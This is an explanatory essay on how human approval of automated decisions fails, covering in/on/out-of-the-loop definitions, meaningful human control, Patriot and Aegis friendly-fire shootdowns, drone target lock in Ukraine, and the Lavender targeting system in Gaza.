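# Removing humans from military and commercial decision loops, and how human sign-off fails

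## What does it mean for a human to be in a decision loop?

Automated systems now propose, and often carry out, actions that people used to decide on themselves. Many of these systems still need a person's approval before they act, but the approval can be very quick. For example, when the radar of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, detects a launch, the system sends an operator a recommended response a split second later. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) says the operator must decide at once whether to give the command to fire, or the defence will not work. In one sense a human makes the decision, but the usual terms for such systems don't specify whether the operator contributes anything besides the command.

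A decision loop is the repeated cycle in which a system gathers information, proposes or selects an action, and then either carries the action out or hands it to someone who does. Engineers used the image of a loop long before today's AI. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case for dropping the term, cites a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA in which M. J. Pedelty sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

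### In, on and out of the loop

Pedelty's two classes have since become three. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene in time. Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons along these lines in 2012, and the same division fits office work. Here are two invented tasks under each arrangement:

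| Position | A €40,000 payment to a new supplier | A request to strike a vehicle | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The software holds the payment until a clerk releases it | The system identifies the vehicle and waits for an operator's command | No action follows |
| On the loop | The software pays after ten minutes unless the clerk stops it | The system attacks while an operator watches, with the power to break off | The action goes ahead |
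| Out of the loop | The software pays at once, and the clerk sees the payment in the next day's accounts | The system finds and attacks the vehicle with nobody placed to stop it | The action goes ahead |

The last column shows what changes when the system stops waiting for the clerk. If the clerk leaves the desk, every payment is held up when the clerk is in the loop but goes through when the clerk is on the loop.

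Official terms do not always match these distinctions. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the US directive on autonomous weapons then in force counted human-supervised weapons, which have a person on the loop, as a kind of autonomous weapon system.

People also draw the loop in different places. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering the car and switching the cruise control on and off, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. People disagree about weapons in the same way. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general whom DiNapoli cites, treats a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker, in *The Centaur's Dilemma*, holds that a human is always in the loop in some way, because a human writes the initial code and chooses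 to deploy the machine. By Baker's definition, every machine has a human in the loop, so requiring one is worthless as a safeguard. It is better to define the loop around a single action that affects somebody, such as one payment or one strike, and to ask who could have stopped it.

### Formal and substantive oversight

Even when the loop is carefully defined, calling someone "in the loop" specifies only where they sit in the sequence and whether the system waits for them, not what they know or do there. DiNapoli complains that, as far as the label goes, the human may as well be asleep at the switch. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, on whose work DiNapoli draws, counted nine roles that a human in the loop may fill, and the label applies equally to all of them. They include correcting errors, slowing the process down, carrying the liability, and simply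 keeping a human job in existence (the "warm body" role).

Oversight is formal when an organisation has assigned a person to approve or supervise decisions, whatever that person does in practice. It is substantive when the person could detect a wrong decision and stop it. A nominal sign-off is an approval given when oversight is formal but not substantive.

Substantive oversight depends on five conditions: time, independent information, competence, authority to refuse, and a motive to use that authority. No treaty or standard sets out this exact list. Published definitions of human control cover most of these conditions in various combinations, but barely address motive.

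Time is the easiest to check. The C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases, gives its operator half a second to override it, according to the military writer Peter W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes. Half a second is too short to weigh evidence, and office workers can face a milder version of the same problem. A clerk who has to release 400 payments in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough for a familiar supplier but is too little for a new one with foreign bank details.

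More time would not help a clerk who has no evidence beyond the software's recommendation. Suppose the screen shows only the payee, the amount and a green mark from the fraud-detection software. The clerk has nothing to check the mark against, and even after an afternoon of thought would only be agreeing with the software. To check the recommendation, the clerk needs information from another source.

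A competent person in the loop understands both the subject of the decision and the machine. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. Control of the steering had accidentally shifted from one station on the bridge to another, which confused the crew. They had minutes to act, authority over their own ship and a strong motive to avoid a collision, but according to the Navy's findings, as DiNapoli recounts them, they didn't know their systems well enough. The National Transportation Safety Board added that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely. The crew were steering a ship rather than approving recommendations, but the case shows that willingness and authority are not enough when a person misreads the machine.

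To have the authority to refuse, a person needs both a working control and permission to use it. Germany designed the NBS Mantis gun system to protect its bases in Afghanistan, with an operator who only had to monitor it. Human Rights Watch could not establish from its sources whether monitoring included the power to override. Office software usually has a "reject" button, but if a clerk needs a manager's signature to reject a payment and none to approve it, the clerk's authority to refuse is limited.

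A reviewer can have all of this and still approve cases without checking them. If the bank counts payments released per hour but not frauds caught, a clerk who stops to phone a supplier just looks slow. Deference to the machine can also weaken the motive to check. Singer observed that few C-RAM operators will challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement.

Meeting one condition well does not make up for missing another. An expert who has only half a second to decide may approve whatever the machine proposed, and so may a novice who has hours. Even when all five conditions are met, reviewers still make mistakes. Some of these come from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it leaves out, despite available evidence against it.

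A nominal sign-off isn't necessarily wrong. An incoming mortar shell leaves very little time to decide, and Singer says the human part in the C-RAM's decisions is mainly its initial programming. But it is a mistake to count the operator's split-second decision as the safeguard when any judgement people exercised came months earlier.

### Who fixes the options

A typical decision loop collects data, nominates candidates for action, ranks them, obtains an approval and executes the result. A person may give the approval after software has done everything before it. If the bank's software screens 4,000 payments a day and sends the clerk only the 30 most suspicious, the other 3,970 go out without anyone looking at them. The clerk cannot catch a fraud among those, however much skill or authority they have. The bank can truthfully say that a human reviews suspicious payments, although the software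 determines which payments count as suspicious.

Armed forces have automated the early stages in much the same way. At Project Convergence 2020, a US demonstration of new military technology that DiNapoli describes, a ground station called TITAN compiled data from various sources. A program called Prometheus used that data to recognise threats and generate target coordinates, and another, FIRESTORM, paired the targets with weapons. Anyone asked for approval at the end of such a chain receives a target already paired with a weapon. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, write that early AI tools for intelligence and surveillance have already narrowed the choices people perceive before any human review begins. They give no figures for the effect, but reviewers can hardly choose options they are never shown.

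The stages also separate two kinds of military system. A decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends or summarises options for a person who formally decides. It may do all the collecting, nominating and ranking, but not the approving. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so no person approves the particular target before the attack. The distinction matters legally. DiNapoli notes that the US directive on autonomous weapons did not apply to any of the three Project Convergence systems because none of them was a weapon.

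The moral importance of the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is disputed. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, argues that both can undermine human judgement to a similar degree. People using an autonomous weapon make general judgements in advance and cannot foresee every circumstance. With decision support, a person authorises the particular target, but the system has already turned raw data into a finished target profile and stripped out the context that gave the data meaning. That context can be decisive. For example, a civilian who joins the fighting loses legal protection only while taking part, so an operator needs to know what the person is doing at that moment. Villar concludes that such authorisation is "nominal input", though the criticism does not apply to software that only displays what its sensors have gathered.

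An operator who can open the underlying footage and has an hour to study it can recover a good deal of context, so the argument is too strong if it means that a machine-made nomination always rules out real judgement. It does hold for an operator who sees the profile and little else. Only the facts of a given operation can show which kind of operator reviewed the nomination.

### Meaningful human control

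Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, coined the phrase "meaningful human control", now used throughout the debate, out of dissatisfaction with the mere presence of a human. DiNapoli traces the term to a 2014 briefing paper, but Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) already calls for such control "over individual attacks". The 2013 paper criticised British policy. A minister had assured parliament that weapons would always be under human control, yet the Ministry of Defence's doctrine held that it could be legal for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human. The phrase "human control" alone seemed compatible with almost any arrangement. Article 36 asked for adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive human action to start each attack, and accountability for the outcome.

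Three years later, Article 36 (2016) explained why it called for "meaningful" human control. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and it is still unacceptable if a person merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding or awareness. The law of war also requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack to verify the target and weigh the likely harm to civilians. If a machine moves from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, nobody makes these checks. Control also weakens as a weapon roams over a larger area or for a longer time, because people and vehicles come and go in ways the commander could not anticipate.

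People who borrow the phrase often drop the words "individual attacks". The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that this causes confusion, because control over a weapon system, over its critical functions and over each attack are different demands. Definitions have also multiplied. DiNapoli compares four, three of which require that a person be able to intervene. DiNapoli rejects this requirement as too narrow and at odds with what states already do, and proposes that control is meaningful if a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes. This definition is easier to satisfy, but it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough.

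*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the fullest philosophical account. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. It then extends "mechanism" from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines, and derives two necessary conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

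Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. For example, it would register children at the target if and only if they were there. A system can give many right answers without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but someone noticed that it was responding to snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

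Tracing means being able to follow an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A drunk driver, for example, is unable to drive well at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot locked into an automatic collision-avoidance system may be responsible for failing to check it before the flight. If the pilot did check, responsibility may pass to the people who designed or maintained the system.

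On this account, having a human in the loop is not enough for control. The system also need not always respond to its operator's reasons, provided that it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others along the chain, such as designers or legislators. That suits a gun that has to fire within a second, but it is less reassuring to anyone relying on the clerk. The tracking test also applies to the clerk, whose approval tracks the facts only if the clerk would have refused a wrong recommendation. A log of ten thousand correct approvals is not enough to establish this, for the same reason that the classifier's good results on ordinary photographs were not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave room for disagreement over whose reasons count, and accept that a system under meaningful human control may still serve bad ends.

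The phrase has since spread well beyond weapons, as *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) observes. Governments have not yet agreed on what human control requires even for weapons. In September 2026, a UN expert group finished three years of work with a report affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate put on record a reservation that these words should not be read as requiring constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. In November, the member states gave experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress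 on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

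## Which weapons already fire without a person approving each shot?

For decades, armed forces have had weapons that can fire without a person approving each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, lists the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, and Harpy-type munitions. Ukraine and Russia have recently begun using drones that complete an attack on their own after losing contact with the pilot.

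### Automatic air defence

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. The crew decides beforehand whether it may fire automatically. If so, the radar finds incoming objects, the computer picks out the threatening ones, and the gun fires. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers its last 1,500 metres in about five seconds, so a sailor has very little time to object. The C-RAM, with its half-second veto, is a land version of the same gun. Some tanks carry even faster defences. Trophy, an Israeli system, stops incoming rockets within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to veto, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*.

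Aegis links a warship's radars, displays and missiles. It can track many targets at once and automatically pair them with weapons. Supervisors have seconds to override the pairing.

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it will not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can also abort the missile in flight. By then people have already made most of the important decisions, including how the software recognises a missile, which codes identify friendly aircraft, which mode to use, and whether the launchers are on standby or ready to fire. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates lower down, among ordinary air traffic, and the Army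 originally instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an interception, and automation has a good record against them. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

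The Harpy is an offensive Israeli weapon, a flying bomb known as a loitering munition. Its operators choose an area and launch it. It then circles over the area, searching for radar signals, and dives into a radar it finds without anyone approving that particular target. A Patriot operator can look at a track on a screen before the missile launches, but the Harpy's operators have to judge in advance that any radar transmitting in the area will belong to the enemy and that nobody who should be spared will be near it.

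### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the same war that showed what Patriot could do against missiles, it destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The software recognised such missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria had to cover models from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land. The crew sent the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and, with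 about one minute to decide, fired.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no cockpit warning. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that every coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, since its flight path was about to change and the software would then have reclassified it. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command's investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

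Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, a figure Americans for Responsible Innovation repeats. The British board's figure of one minute is better supported, because the board investigated this specific event and had witness statements from both countries. Hawley mentions the shorter time only in passing, in a remark about ballistic missiles. Even a full minute did not give the crew independent information. The missing IFF reply may have looked like confirmation, but the software had already used it as one of its criteria for classifying the track.

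Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing the pilot.

In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

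Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which accepted the error. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake, and everyone grew more confident. The centre then ordered two missiles launched. The summary doesn't explain how anyone mistook a plane for a much faster missile. Hawley's version does, and his team had read documents from the official inquiries, but he published it 14 years after the event. If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because an officer approved a shot without knowing it, whereas Central Command's summary implies that people approved it deliberately, relying on two reports that seemed to confirm each other but came from the same kind of system.

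The Defense Science Board pointed to a more general problem. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq nine enemy missiles arrived among some 41,000 coalition flights. US Patriot units wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one per 20,000 flights but 18% of the 11 engagements those units made in the whole war. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, software that rarely misidentifies friendly aircraft can still be wrong in a large share of its alarms, and an operator who has learned to trust the system will not expect this.

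Training had not prepared Patriot crews for this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that officers had spent 12 years training mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied. Hawley reports that the Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the training did not cover this.

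The Air Force first barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that war. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a rule to be practical, so the rule might have led to losses if Iraq had launched more of them. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control and for repairs to the IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises for years. The Army added oversight to its firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but did not lengthen training much. In a 2006 test of software meant to correct the problems, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

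### When the crew is wrong and the data are right

The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 suggests that relying less on the machine is not a sufficient answer to the Patriot cases. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, equipped with Aegis, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

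The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with data recorded aboard the USS *Vincennes*. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared with the Iranian military, and headed towards the ship. An operator picked up a military identification friend or foe (IFF) code and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had pointed the IFF equipment at the airfield, and the equipment does not follow a moving target unless someone adjusts it by hand.

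The sailor responsible for the air picture then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The aircraft was actually climbing, and the sailor's display would have shown this. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same information on their own console but passed on the report without checking it. The captain was watching the gunboats and relied on the adviser. About seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire, but the captain had less than a minute to decide.

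Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested that a crew convinced it faced an F-14 may have rejected information that did not fit. How much the altitude error mattered is uncertain. The general in charge of Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single piece of information would have settled the matter, because there was so little time and so much else was unclear. Both defended the captain, and Crowe put the main blame on Iran. The US military was investigating itself, so those judgements deserve some caution, but the recordings clearly show that the airliner was climbing.

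The error was not purely human, because the large display in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe recommended looking at ways to add this. Letting Aegis make the decision might not have saved the airliner, because the system measured altitude correctly but was not designed to identify types of aircraft.

A more recent Aegis case combines both kinds of failure. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile, and narrowly missed a second F/A-18. Both airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on duty did not know it was down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Navy investigators nonetheless found that the captain's decision to fire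 was wrong given all the information available. Someone called over the radio for the shooting to stop, but the officer running the watch did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, some of which affected other ships, and has started 15 training initiatives.

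### Drones that finish the attack alone

Air defence crews hand over the decision to fire because they have only seconds. Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose control because the radio link breaks. Both armies jam the video and command signals between pilot and drone, as well as satellite navigation. A jammed drone may crash or miss if it depends on its pilot, but may still reach the target if it can steer itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers jamming the strongest military argument for autonomy, but also the situation in which autonomy is most dangerous, because nobody can call the weapon back.

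The usual remedy is target lock, or terminal guidance. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes how it works. The pilot finds a target through the drone's camera, selects it and marks it for the guidance software. The software tracks the object from one image to the next and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. The link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a US-made strike drone, can lose its satellite connection by diving steeply.

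The human therefore keeps the choice of target but may lose the ability to change it. The pilot is in the loop until the lock, may be on the loop while the link lasts, and is out of the loop once the link is gone. If a targeted lorry turns out to be an ambulance, or a civilian walks up to it, the pilot might see this and turn the drone away, but only if the link still works. The time between lock and impact depends on the distance. LITAVR, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, can lock on from up to two kilometres away, according to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*. At 200 km/h, covering that distance takes 36 seconds. LITAVR's operator confirms the target by sight and presses a button marked "Intercept", and can still control the thrust or detonate the drone remotely while the connection holds.

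Target lock has spread quickly. A video from early 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock on to an armoured vehicle and then veer off at the last minute. TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025) reported that Ukrainian pilots were relying increasingly on AI guidance by December 2024. But the Institute for the Study of War (2025) found in June 2025 that both sides had struggled to use machine learning at the front and had turned instead to drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. Trench Art, a military news site, dates the large-scale use of target lock to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on mid-range ones.

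The best figure for a single weapon type comes from *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), which reports that Ukraine used that many in about three months, or more than 100 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Both claims rest on one unnamed defence source, and neither establishes how many targets the software chose. A reference work that Rozouvan cites credits the Hornet with detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously, but this describes what the drone can do, not how crews use it. UNIAN reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that all the systems now on the battlefield keep a human in the loop to a considerable degree. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*,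 published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, similarly found that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves.

Evidence on accuracy is much weaker, and the number of drones launched does not show how often they hit. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30% and 50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. That figure is an estimate, and Rozouvan gives no hit rate for the Hornet to compare it with. A fair comparison would also need similar targets and jamming. Euromaidan Press reported that a pilot in Ukraine's 110th brigade who had tested AI targeting called it "raw, unfinished tech" and found it poor at following moving vehicles. Later versions may well be better.

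### Where the choice of target is less clear

Some drones described as autonomous only navigate by themselves. In October 2026, a Ukrainian defence adviser warned that Russia had fitted Geran attack drones with a system that compares camera images with stored map imagery (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). This makes the drones harder to jam, but it does not mean they choose their targets. A person can pick a building before launch and let the software find the way.

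Other designs leave more to the software. Ukraine said that some of the drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases lost their signal, continued along planned routes using AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases, and perhaps the type of aircraft, but the software may have chosen the individual aircraft. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a similar design, in which an operator guides a drone to an area and the drone searches for a target there if contact fails. This design is closer to a Harpy than to a target lock. The same expert warned that an error on a long flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops, and expected operators to remain necessary.

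In July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), analysis of the debris showed that the drone had chosen its own target using AI. If that is correct, the strike would be among the clearest cases of a drone killing civilians whom no person had selected. But LB.ua does not set out the analysis, and it makes the claim in the introduction to an interview with the communications director of The Fourth Law, a company that sells drone guidance modules. Investigators can learn from debris what equipment a drone carried, but it is harder to tell whether a pilot had marked the petrol station before impact.

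Russian military sources claim that Ukrainian drones home in on soldiers' faces and body heat, but Litnarovych notes in *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces* that nobody has independently verified this.

The best-known disputed case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that may have been used autonomously in Libya in 2020, though the public evidence does not settle this. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces there had used the drone against retreating fighters, and described it as able to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had selected anyone without an operator, or that they had killed anyone while doing so, but many news reports described the incident as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people.

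## How closely were AI-generated targets in Gaza checked?

In Gaza, Israeli personnel approved targets that software had suggested, whereas nobody approves the particular radar that a Harpy attacks. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and its critics agree that personnel gave this approval, but disagree about how carefully anyone checked the targets first.

The most detailed account is *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They described three systems. Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marked buildings. "Where's Daddy?" tracked marked people and alerted an officer when they entered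 their family homes. All three are decision-support systems, because a person still had to order the attack.

### From score to strike

Lavender's developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled those members. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses.

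Imagine a man in Gaza who uses a phone that once belonged to a Hamas member, which Abraham's sources named as one cause of false matches. By their account, his name would have gone through the following stages in the early weeks of the war:

| Stage | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Gave the man a high score | Chose the training examples |
| Marking | Listed everyone above a cut-off | Set the cut-off, and sometimes lowered it |
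| Checking | Supplied the name | Spent about 20 seconds confirming that the target was male |
| Tracking | Linked him to a house and sent an alert when he seemed to be home | Entered his name in the tracker, then marked the house for bombing |
| Counting civilians | Estimated how many people were in the house | Compared the estimate with the number allowed |
| Attack | No role reported | Chose a bomb, authorised the strike and carried it out |
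| Aftermath | No role reported | Usually did not check who had died, if the target was junior |

People made decisions at every stage before the bomb fell, but many of those decisions covered thousands of names at once. The only required check on whether this man was a militant was to confirm that the target was male, which would not have ruled him out.

That check rested on the assumption that the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake. The check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the latter kind. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

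The later stages also had weaknesses. The software estimated the number of civilians in a house from the number who lived there before the war and the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If that share was half, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five, even if displaced families had moved in. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there. Another described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere by the time the bomb fell at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Nobody checked the results of most strikes on junior targets, so the officers had little chance of learning how often they were wrong.

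### Reviewing 37,000 names

Four of the six sources said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. B. called this the peak, because the total changed with the cut-off. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours.

A separate Washington Post investigation from December 2024, which the NZ Herald republished, helps to put that in proportion. It described a target centre with about 300 soldiers working around the clock, where vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. If those 300 people had divided the whole list equally, their workload would have been:

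| Time per name | Total hours | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.7 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 62 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 617 |

At half an hour per name, the reviews would have taken each soldier about eight working days, assuming eight-hour days and no other duties. The soldiers did have other duties, so the delay would have been longer, but reviews of that length were feasible. One of Abraham's sources defended the short check by saying that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. That judgement about priorities fits the numbers better than the claim that longer reviews were impossible. B. described doing dozens of 20-second checks a day, and 50 of them would take only about 17 minutes.

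More time would have helped only if the officers had used it to ask more questions. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Roughly, an attacker has to decide which kinds of people are lawful targets, whether this person is one of them, and where the person is, and a male voice provides very little evidence for any of these decisions.

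The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If 10% of all 37,000 marked people were misidentified, that would be about 3,700 people. This is not a count of victims, since the military did not approve or attack everyone on the list.

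The estimate is also rough. With a sample of 300, for example, sampling error alone would give a 95% margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way, or a range of 2,400 to 5,000 people. Lowering the cut-off would normally add weaker matches and so raise the error rate. Hamas also governed Gaza, so affiliation with it is a looser test than membership of its armed wing. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants.

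A 10 per cent error rate might still be better than exhausted analysts would have managed, but none of the published accounts gives a rate for people doing the same job. B. trusted the statistics more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". However, two people told the Post that an audit of one of the military's language-processing tools had found it less accurate than a human officer.

### The military's reply

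The military rejected Abraham's account in a statement that the Guardian reproduced in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that information systems were "merely tools for analysts". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine every target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the military's own additional restrictions.

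According to the same statement, procedures also required an assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and the military did not strike if the harm would be excessive. The military said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, that it had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and that Hamas used civilians as human shields.

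According to a longer explanation by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The Gospel may suggest that an analyst look at a building, but the analyst must examine the sources behind the suggestion. Neither the Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for choosing a target. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, an Israeli military source adds that planners and lawyers review a proposed strike before it reaches the commander, who can reconsider an approved strike if new information arrives.

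If officers followed these rules and had time to do so, their oversight would be substantive, because the analyst would have evidence besides the software's output and several people could refuse. But none of these replies gives the average review time or the share of recommendations that reviewers rejected.

### How far the accounts conflict

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Christopher Elliott, 2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that much of the disagreement comes from comparing the system's design with its use. Both sides say that the software gathers intelligence and flags possible targets for an analyst, and that a person then approves them. But the military describes how the process is supposed to work, while Abraham's sources describe how people worked in the first weeks of the war. Elliott also notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews.

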